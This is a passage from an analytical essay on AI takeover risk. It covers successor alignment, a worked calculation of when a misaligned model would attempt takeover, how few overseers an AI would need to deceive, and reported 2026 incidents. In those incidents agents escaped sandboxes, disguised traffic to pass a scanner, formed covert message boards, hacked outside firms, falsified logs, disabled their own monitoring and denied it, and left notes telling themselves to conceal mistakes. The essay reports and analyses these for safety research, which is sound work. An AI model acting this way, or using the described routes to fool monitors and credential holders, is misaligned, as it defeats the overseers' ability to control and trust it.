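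Salib expects an AI to recognise this danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can solve alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* similarly argues that the harder alignment is, the more reason a misaligned AI has not to improve itself, which challenges fears of a fast takeoff by misaligned AI.

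Salib accepts that greater intelligence is useful, but doubts that a smarter AI would use it for the goals of the AI that built it. One common answer, which appears in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, is that an AI able to improve itself probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. This doesn't really address Salib's doubt about whose goals the smarter AI would pursue.

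A better answer is that the developer, not the AI working inside it, decides whether to train a successor. Salib allows that people might push AI past human level, including by running millions of human-level copies and letting them coordinate freely, which is very close to what a developer would do in the takeover argument. If the developer is going to train the next model anyway, a misaligned model that doesn't take part has no influence over its successor's goals, and it may prefer even unreliable influence to none.

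An AI system could instead try to stop its successor. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt data, add bugs and produce misleading results to hold back human researchers. A company that closely measures its progress could notice persistent sabotage of this kind. The sabotage would also slow the feedback loop that the fast versions of the takeover argument rely on.

Aligning a successor may also be easier for a model than for humans. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes an optimistic case for letting trustworthy AIs align their successors. Each generation would only have to align one slightly more capable than itself, and AIs might find AI minds easier to interpret because they "think" in the same language. This reasoning applies equally well to untrustworthy AIs. A misaligned model might know its own goals better than its developers do, and could try to reproduce them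 in its successor by repeating the training that produced them.

Small steps can still add up to a large drift. If each generation had a 90% chance of preserving the original goals, the chance of preserving them through ten generations would be only about 35%.

A misaligned model might accept a successor with different goals if that successor kept it running and gave it some resources. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 avoids having to work out all its own values by building its successor solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. A simple goal may be easier to pass on than several competing ones, but the model would still need a reliable way to instil it.

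### Acting early or waiting

A model that can't rely on its successor to share its goals has a reason to attempt a takeover before the company replaces or retrains it. Its chances may be poor now, but it may never get a better opportunity.

The choice can be put as a simple calculation, with invented numbers for illustration. Suppose the model counts a failed attempt and replacement as equally worthless. It should then act now if:

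chance of success now > chance of success later × probability that it is still in place and unchanged

If an AI has a 10% chance of taking over whether it acts now or later, and a 60% chance of lasting until then with its goals intact, waiting gives it a 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% chance of taking over with those goals. Acting now gives it a 10% chance, so it acts now, even though it will probably fail.

Waiting becomes better once the later chance rises above about 17%, which might happen if the company keeps giving the model more access. A partly matching successor also makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the successor would have a 50% chance of taking over, and the first model valued that outcome 30% as much as its own success. Being replaced would then be worth 0.15 instead of nothing:

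| Assumptions | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Later chance 10%, replacement worthless | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Later chance 30%, replacement worthless | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Later chance 10%, successor partly shares its goals | 0.10 | 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12 |

If Salib is right that misaligned models can't align their successors, the company is less likely to face a line of models with a common goal, but each model has more reason to make a risky attempt at takeover while it can. Most such attempts would fail, and a failure the company noticed would give it a warning that a patient model would not. Frequent retraining has a similar effect because it makes a model's goals less likely to last.

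The calculation leaves out anything the model values about its present situation. A model that cared about finishing its current work, or expected people to treat it reasonably well, would need much better odds before risking a takeover.

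## The people who remain at a heavily automated developer

A failed takeover attempt serves as a warning only if somebody at the company recognises it. Anthropic has disclosed a case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and their human operators didn't notice. According to Webull, nobody caught it until a manual review three days later. An open refusal should be fairly easy to spot, whereas a scheming model would try to avoid attention.

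People at a heavily automated developer still do several jobs that could stop a takeover. They set research priorities, approve large training runs, review work, hold credentials and physical access to the machines, and raise the alarm when something looks wrong. Any of these jobs can reach a point where someone still does it but no longer affects the outcome. Staff in that position are like a viewer Cotra imagines, a person from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries, who could stop the film at any time but would have little idea when to do it.

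### Priorities and approvals

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that people still direct the research. OpenAI said in September that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

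OpenAI's usage data fit this account. When OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. People also intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that people can intervene in an agent's work without understanding it. For example, a researcher can see an experiment crash and tell the agent to try again without reading any of the code. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, even on the most open-ended tasks. This could be because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people catch fewer of them.

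Setting priorities gives people little control when they choose between options that AI has prepared, using results that AI has summarised. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". He said he barely looked at raw code any more.

The advice is also getting better. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the test doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. But if AI advice keeps improving, following it will usually be the right decision, and researchers who always follow it will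 have no influence on the research, even though they still work at the company.

Large training runs suit human judgement better, because there are few of them and a company can spend time on each. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which is too strong for some approvals. Someone who doesn't understand a training run can still delay it, ask for more tests or refuse on general grounds, but would struggle to tell a sabotaged run from a sound one and so might well stop the wrong one.

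### Reviewing the work

A rough calculation shows how little time people might have for review. It uses Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents and an invented staff of 2,000:

- 30,000 agents × 24 hours = 720,000 agent-hours a day
- 2,000 staff × 8 hours = 16,000 human hours a day
- 720,000 ÷ 16,000 = 45 agent-hours for each human hour

Staff who did nothing but check the agents would have 80 seconds for each hour of agent work, or 20 seconds if they spent a quarter of their day checking.

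OpenAI measured a much lower ratio. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a person who checked agents' work full-time would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. But the ratio had been below one until June. An agent can also write far more code in an hour than a person, so even 19 minutes may not be enough to check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to human review at a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company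 attributed about 90% of them to AI.

The number of reviewers grew by half while the total number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Much of the reviewing moved to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
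| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, assuming the percentages and the total start from the same period.

Code quality doesn't seem to have fallen. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures are even less useful for detecting sabotage, because developers undo a change when it causes trouble, and a flaw that an AI had planted for later use would cause none until the AI used it.

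An AI developer might review its code more carefully than this company did, since a mistake could do more damage, but it would also have more agents to review. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. That rate was far lower for accounts that ran fleets of automated agents.

People also become less inclined to check each action as they get used to an agent. According to a summary of usage data posted on a CFA UK forum, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Approving fewer steps and interrupting more often could be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose mistakes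 are visible, but it would work less well against an agent that was careful to make nothing look wrong.

Reviewers may lose the skills they need as well. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and didn't make them significantly faster on average. Experienced AI researchers start with much more knowledge than someone learning a library, but they also need to keep up with methods that change every few months.

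Automated review can make up for some of this. Anthropic found that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai. Mint reports that an automated monitor also screens every action by the agents on Anthropic's main platform before it happens. In August the monitor blocked about 21,000 of a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. No human workforce could screen a billion decisions a month, so for most agent actions the practical choice is AI review or none. The remaining staff then have to judge whether they can trust the AI reviewers, which is difficult if the reviewers run on the same model as the agents.

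### Testing whether staff still understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure human understanding directly. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors embedded in the company choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They then question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student, for up to about 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. Each important part needs at least one person who can explain it.

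If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team can explain it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires evidence of human understanding for development to continue.

The number of audits needed depends on how widespread the problem is. If a fraction p of projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is:

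1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. So a company could detect a general loss of understanding with few audits, but would probably miss an isolated case. If an AI had sabotaged one project in a thousand, and nothing else had made the auditors suspicious, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of selecting that project.

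The audits also don't require staff to explain the model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. A team could therefore pass with a full understanding of its training code and still not know what goals the resulting model had. The main benefit of the audits may be that researchers who might face one next month would have more reason to read what their agents wrote. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people checked an automated system's work more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

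### Refusing, reporting and switching off

Staff can be an important safeguard without understanding everything, because they can refuse to do something, tell outsiders about it or turn the machines off.

OpenAI's response to the July 2026 Hugging Face attack shows that a company can still switch off important systems. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff had clear evidence of a serious problem by then, so the episode doesn't show what they would do if the evidence were ambiguous.

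Later restrictions on one of OpenAI's models affected the company's research less. In August, OpenAI began requiring its Astra model to run in more secure research environments. The computing power used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by using other models. Being able to switch models makes it less disruptive for a company to restrict one it distrusts, which is good for safety. It also means that restricting one model may hardly slow the company down.

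People with physical access to a data centre can cut its power, and software running there has no direct way to stop them. But they would have to know which machines to switch off and be willing to cut off customers and colleagues who were using them. Employees also hold the credentials required for actions that the company doesn't let agents take alone, such as copying a model's weights. These credentials offer less protection if employees let agents work through employee accounts, because each agent may then have the employee's permissions.

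Whistleblowing works only if employees have something to report and outsiders take it seriously. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that one employee can get a lot of attention. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Ghaffary credits the resignation with adding momentum to public concern about existential risk in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But when its most worried employees leave, a company loses some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

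Employees can threaten to leave together, but automation weakens the threat because a company can keep going with fewer people if agents do most of the work. For now, a mass walkout would still be very disruptive, since Anthropic says none of the research and development it measures is fully autonomous.

### Secrecy, pressure and dependence

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can raise an alarm. In the fictional *AI 2027*, the developer keeps a dangerous model in house and limits knowledge of its full abilities to the immediate team, company leaders, security staff and a few dozen government officials, though Chinese spies also know. The company has a good reason for secrecy, since wider knowledge would make theft easier. But an engineer who doesn't know what the model can do is less likely to recognise that its behaviour is dangerous.

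Anthropic plans to offset some of this by embedding outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators would depend less on the company for their careers and might find it easier to report bad news. But they could be misled in the same way as the staff if they relied on the company's agents to explain its systems.

Everyday reliance on AI may also reduce contact between colleagues. OpenAI says that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where its teams help troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee described small favours between colleagues as creating "a little mutual awareness" that disappears when everyone asks Claude instead. This matters for safety because people often discover problems by comparing what they have seen. Two researchers who each see the same odd result may dismiss it on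 their own, but investigate if they learn that the other saw it too.

Commercial pressure discourages careful checking even when everyone understands the risk. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra warned against relying on AI without enough checking, but she also said that checking everything would slow progress. Companies can choose something in between, such as checking only changes to security systems and training data. Still, each additional check takes time, and its benefit is invisible if nothing goes wrong. In *AI 2027*, the company assumes its alignment methods work well enough unless someone proves otherwise. Proving this would be very difficult for an employee who has only a suspicion and whose evidence comes from the AI they suspect.

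An AI might also manipulate people directly, as Alex does with its evaluators in Cotra's story. A model that works with the same researchers every day would have many chances to learn what convinces each of them. It might not need to be unusually persuasive, since people who already accept its advice on most decisions would have little reason to treat one more recommendation differently.

### How few people an AI would need to fool

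The size of a company's workforce is a poor guide to how hard the company would be to deceive, because an AI only has to deceive the people who would otherwise notice and stop a particular action. There may be very few of them. Anthropic's monitoring system passes about 50 transcripts a week to humans. If each takes half an hour to read, one person could read them all in 25 hours. A few more people might approve a training run or decide whether to keep using a model, as an oversight committee does in *AI 2027*.

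Adding reviewers helps a great deal if they work independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a problem. The chance that all of them miss it is about 12% with 20 reviewers (0.9²⁰) and about 0.5% with 50. But if they all read the same AI-written summary, one convincing summary may be enough for the AI to mislead all of them. A company would therefore gain more from having a few people examine the original records than from showing the summary to more people.

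Winning people over is different from deceiving them. An AI that wanted someone to copy its weights might need only one willing employee with the right credentials, but anyone it approached could report it. If half of employees would do so, an AI that approached three of them would have only a one-in-eight chance of avoiding a report. It would be safer to get help from people who thought they were doing their normal jobs, for example by asking an engineer to approve a routine-looking change in permissions. A company can make both methods harder by requiring two people to approve such changes, provided that the second person investigates the request separately. (An executive who deliberately turned the AI to personal use would be a different danger, since that person might be able to override the rule.)

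To keep control of a company, an AI would have to hide its activities from engineers, security staff, managers and outside evaluators for as long as any of them could still shut it down. Someone might discover the plot by accident while investigating a slow server or an unexpected bill. This becomes less likely as the company hands such work to AI agents, because the agent that investigates may be another copy of the AI responsible.

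## What agents inside AI companies have done so far

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated a server failure and found that AI agents taking a security test had gained control of the server and overloaded it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its security tests two days later. Within a week, agents in those tests had broken into another company's systems.

The cases AI companies disclosed in 2026 come from three settings. In internal use, staff give an agent real work. In evaluations, the company gives it artificial tasks to measure what it can do, sometimes with safeguards switched off. In training, the company rewards it for succeeding at many tasks. The takeover argument is mainly about internal use, but most of the evidence comes from evaluations and training.

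### A long-running model in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to it, then paused that access because the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun and found a way to train the small model faster. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the speedrun's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to keep it offline, then posted the results there. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants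 had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the idea, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was sending to get past the scanner. It told the user what it was doing, and its written reasoning gave the same explanation.

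OpenAI attributes the model's behavior to persistence. The model's openness about evading a scanner supports that explanation, because a scheming model would have had good reason to hide it. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. It trained the model to remember them better and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

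OpenAI then reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing sessions. It did no damage, but a model with worse aims could do a lot of damage that way. OpenAI restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no further serious evasion.

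### Two months of warnings

On the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence that agents in one of its evaluations had attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work in teams, and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

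The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could all install software from the same server. In May, during training, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach had left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

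| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes during training, and later got onto the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server during a security test | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws |
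| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | Restarted the security tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Responders knew in June that agents were using the server as a message board, but by early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. The problem was therefore partly organisational, and more monitoring alone would not have solved it.

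The delay also meant that OpenAI trained the research model while the first board was running, and OpenAI thinks this made the model more likely to set up another board during the July tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who had written the story of Alex four years earlier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them joined the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

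Many of the agents had impossible tasks and used the board mainly to work out how to cheat. One agent took charge of much of this work and wrote about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others passed assignments on or developed signals for claiming a job and vetoing another agent's plan. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would teach the group something.

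Together, the agents achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a long time. But they duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and by 13 July they still had no general way of cheating the test.

On 11 July, an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 took part. They went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and downloaded four private collections of code. METR found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

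This is the best evidence so far on whether copies of a model would act together, which Karnofsky's essay assumed. A conspiracy is expected to be fragile because a few copies might refuse to join and report it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, so at most about 50 held back. The July alerts that OpenAI describes came from its monitoring systems, not from any of those 50. However, an agent in an isolated test may have had no obvious way to report anything.

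The conspiracy was also unusually easy to join, because the agents were all trying to get past the same scoring system and none had to give up a goal of its own, except in the experiments that put its task at risk. Copies planning to take over a company would have to agree on much more. The 1,200 were also a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched, although most of the rest presumably never found the board.

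### Why the agents did it

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal from Hugging Face, while METR thinks they were mainly looking there for information about how the scoring worked.

METR's explanation fits the details better. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them attacked a company to learn how to get round this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

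Impossible tasks were an important cause. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to find weaknesses in the surrounding systems had become more common over the training runs behind the research model. It also thinks that teaching models to collaborate through an official tool led them to improvise their own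 channels.

Cotra had predicted something close to this in 2022, arguing that training would reward a model for raising its score by deception. In her scenario, this habit eventually leads to a takeover. In July, it led the agents to seek passwords, internet access and control of servers, as the instrumental convergence hypothesis would broadly predict, but they sought these things for a test. Their focus on Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after many of their runs had ended and the break-in had produced little information about the scorer. Agents seeking lasting control of Hugging Face would have had more reason to continue.

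This judgement depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which could be misleading. The agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries. All the cases METR noticed were small trials. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no reasoning about falsifying records to fool people. Agents that discussed deception so openly were probably not hiding a second plan, but METR can't rule out more sophisticated falsification that it missed.

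METR had too much material to read unaided, so it relied on AI to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. The AI was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that it was often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

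The investigators also did not try to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this should try to do so and trace the behaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

### Control of OpenAI's own systems

The agents' actions inside OpenAI may matter more to the takeover argument than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents began tampering with its research systems on 9 July to make their tests easier. On 19 July, they took control of one machine and spread to others connected to it. That day, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found keys that earlier agents had left behind. They used the keys to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster of machines that OpenAI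 manages as a unit.

Those actions finally set off an alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked it whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The keys matter because an agent's files can remain after its run ends. The agents that found the keys were instances of a different model and did not need to share the earlier agents' plans to use them. A developer that shuts down a group of misbehaving agents therefore also has to find anything they left for other agents to use.

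Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* pairs his remark with a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for days, so Russell's claim has some basis. But the access he describes was within OpenAI's research systems, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customers' data.

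OpenAI could also still stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. Within hours on 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. Confirming that nothing was still running took longer. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. A model trying to stay in control would presumably have made this much harder.

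OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented most of this. In an evaluation it created after the incident, a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software used in customers' versions. An automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is reassuring about the products OpenAI sells, but less so about its internal systems, where, as OpenAI acknowledges, research work often runs without those safeguards.

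### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during security tests. The breaches are evidence that Anthropic's models would attack outsiders without permission. However, the tests ran separately from the company's sensitive internal systems and involved no internal loss of control comparable to OpenAI's.

Testers outside Anthropic and OpenAI have seen similar behaviour. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes a British government evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. A fault in one company's training or test software could not easily explain all these cases.

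### A German wiki and six more reports

In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported the next case, in which OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The agents had again been using the site as a message board. People had made only about 20 edits to it in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public and promised a system for reporting such incidents.

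OpenAI published its first six reports under that system later in the month. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarises them. Two were about agents communicating through channels they weren't supposed to use. Two were about a model inventing information, in one case after it had used exposed credentials without permission and still failed to find the figures it needed. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training telling its future self to conceal mistakes, for example by being "transparent only if asked".

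The remaining report describes behavior closest to the motives that the takeover argument depends on. During training, an unreleased version of Astra wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints and feel "no obligation to be subservient". In the same passage, it told itself that it does not answer to companies or governments. It wrote such notes 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent but a cause for concern.

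A model that took such notes seriously would be harder to control, and notes to a future self could help an attitude outlast a single task. But the passage is about independence and contains no plan to take anything from anyone. Its wording also resembles the prompts people write to make chatbots drop their rules, which a model could have learned to imitate. Without evidence that the notes changed the model's behavior, they are a weak sign of a lasting aim.

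OpenAI's reporting system is voluntary, so the company can still choose not to disclose an incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events and that legislators should expand those laws. Posting on a dormant wiki would probably not count as a reportable incident under California's law.

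The published cases are also only a small part of what the companies are examining. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. This number is hard to interpret. Anthropic's main platform alone screens about a billion agent decisions a month, so even a very low rate of misbehaviour would produce many episodes. Most of the episodes may also be trivial.

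### The September pause and what followed

On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that agents searching American government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. Others copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluator Transluce said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

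The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, so the government websites may not have been the main reason. OpenAI had spent much of the summer restricting its agents' internet access, so another escape was worrying even if it did little harm.

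OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the improved environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

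New cases kept appearing during ordinary coding work. In early October, two agents weakened monitoring that applied to them, and one then denied doing so, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both had treated routine instructions as permission to do this. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. Secretly copying email sounds much more like scheming than searching for test answers does, but scripts the agent never ran are little evidence of what it meant to do.

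Employees' private accounts are more alarming. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that keeping them under control during tests had sometimes been impossible. The sources are unnamed and the report gives few details of the tests, so outsiders can't check whether "impossible" means that a model escaped or wouldn't follow instructions. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI, which had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, replied that its new safety requirements could delay models.

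### Developers' risk ratings and safety cases

Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. In September 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment "low". That rating can be consistent with the July break-ins, because a model can misbehave often without being likely to cause a catastrophe. But the rating depends on how well Anthropic can detect serious misalignment, and its audits before the break-ins did not reveal how badly the models might behave.

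METR's separate assessment of four developers, which covered February and March, judged only whether agents could start a rogue deployment. It left out ways AI might indirectly weaken human control and make a later takeover easier, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The July attack began with agents leaving notes on a server and only later became a rogue operation, so the two kinds of risk may be hard to separate in practice.

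OpenAI has become more explicit about the danger of unreleased models, acknowledging in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that much of the work on Astra remained paused while OpenAI upgraded its systems, and that safety research would be the first work moved to the secured systems.

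In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers already use them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. The proposal would move the check from a model's release to its training, which is when OpenAI's agents first learned to leave one another notes.

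The events of July suggest how such a requirement could help and how it could fail. If OpenAI had written a safety case on 7 July, before restarting its tests, someone would have had to explain why agents had been using a server as a message board, which might have alerted the leaders who didn't know about it. But OpenAI could also have pointed to the flaws it had just fixed and the credentials it had withdrawn, and concluded that the agents could no longer communicate, when in fact they had a new board running the next day.

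## From control of one developer to control of the wider world

OpenAI shut down the agents that took over parts of its research systems in July 2026. Suppose a future group of misaligned copies prevented their developer from doing the same. They would control what the monitoring showed and staff would approve whatever they recommended, so in practice the company would do what they wanted. The copies would have vast compute, the company's revenue, and software that millions of people use. But the company would still be in a country with police and an army, and it would buy its chips and most of its electricity from other firms.

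Amodei writes that the main thing AI companies lack is the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough to allow complete world domination. Copies that had such an advantage when they took over the developer could act at once, but otherwise they would have to build one while people could still stop them.

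### An AI headquarters

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay starts from a weakness in the AIs' position. Most of their servers would be in a few places, and people who realised what was happening could attack those places or shut them down. The AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

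- The AIs could use security holes in a company's servers to create lasting "fakery". They would seem to be working on the company's projects while using its server farm for their own.
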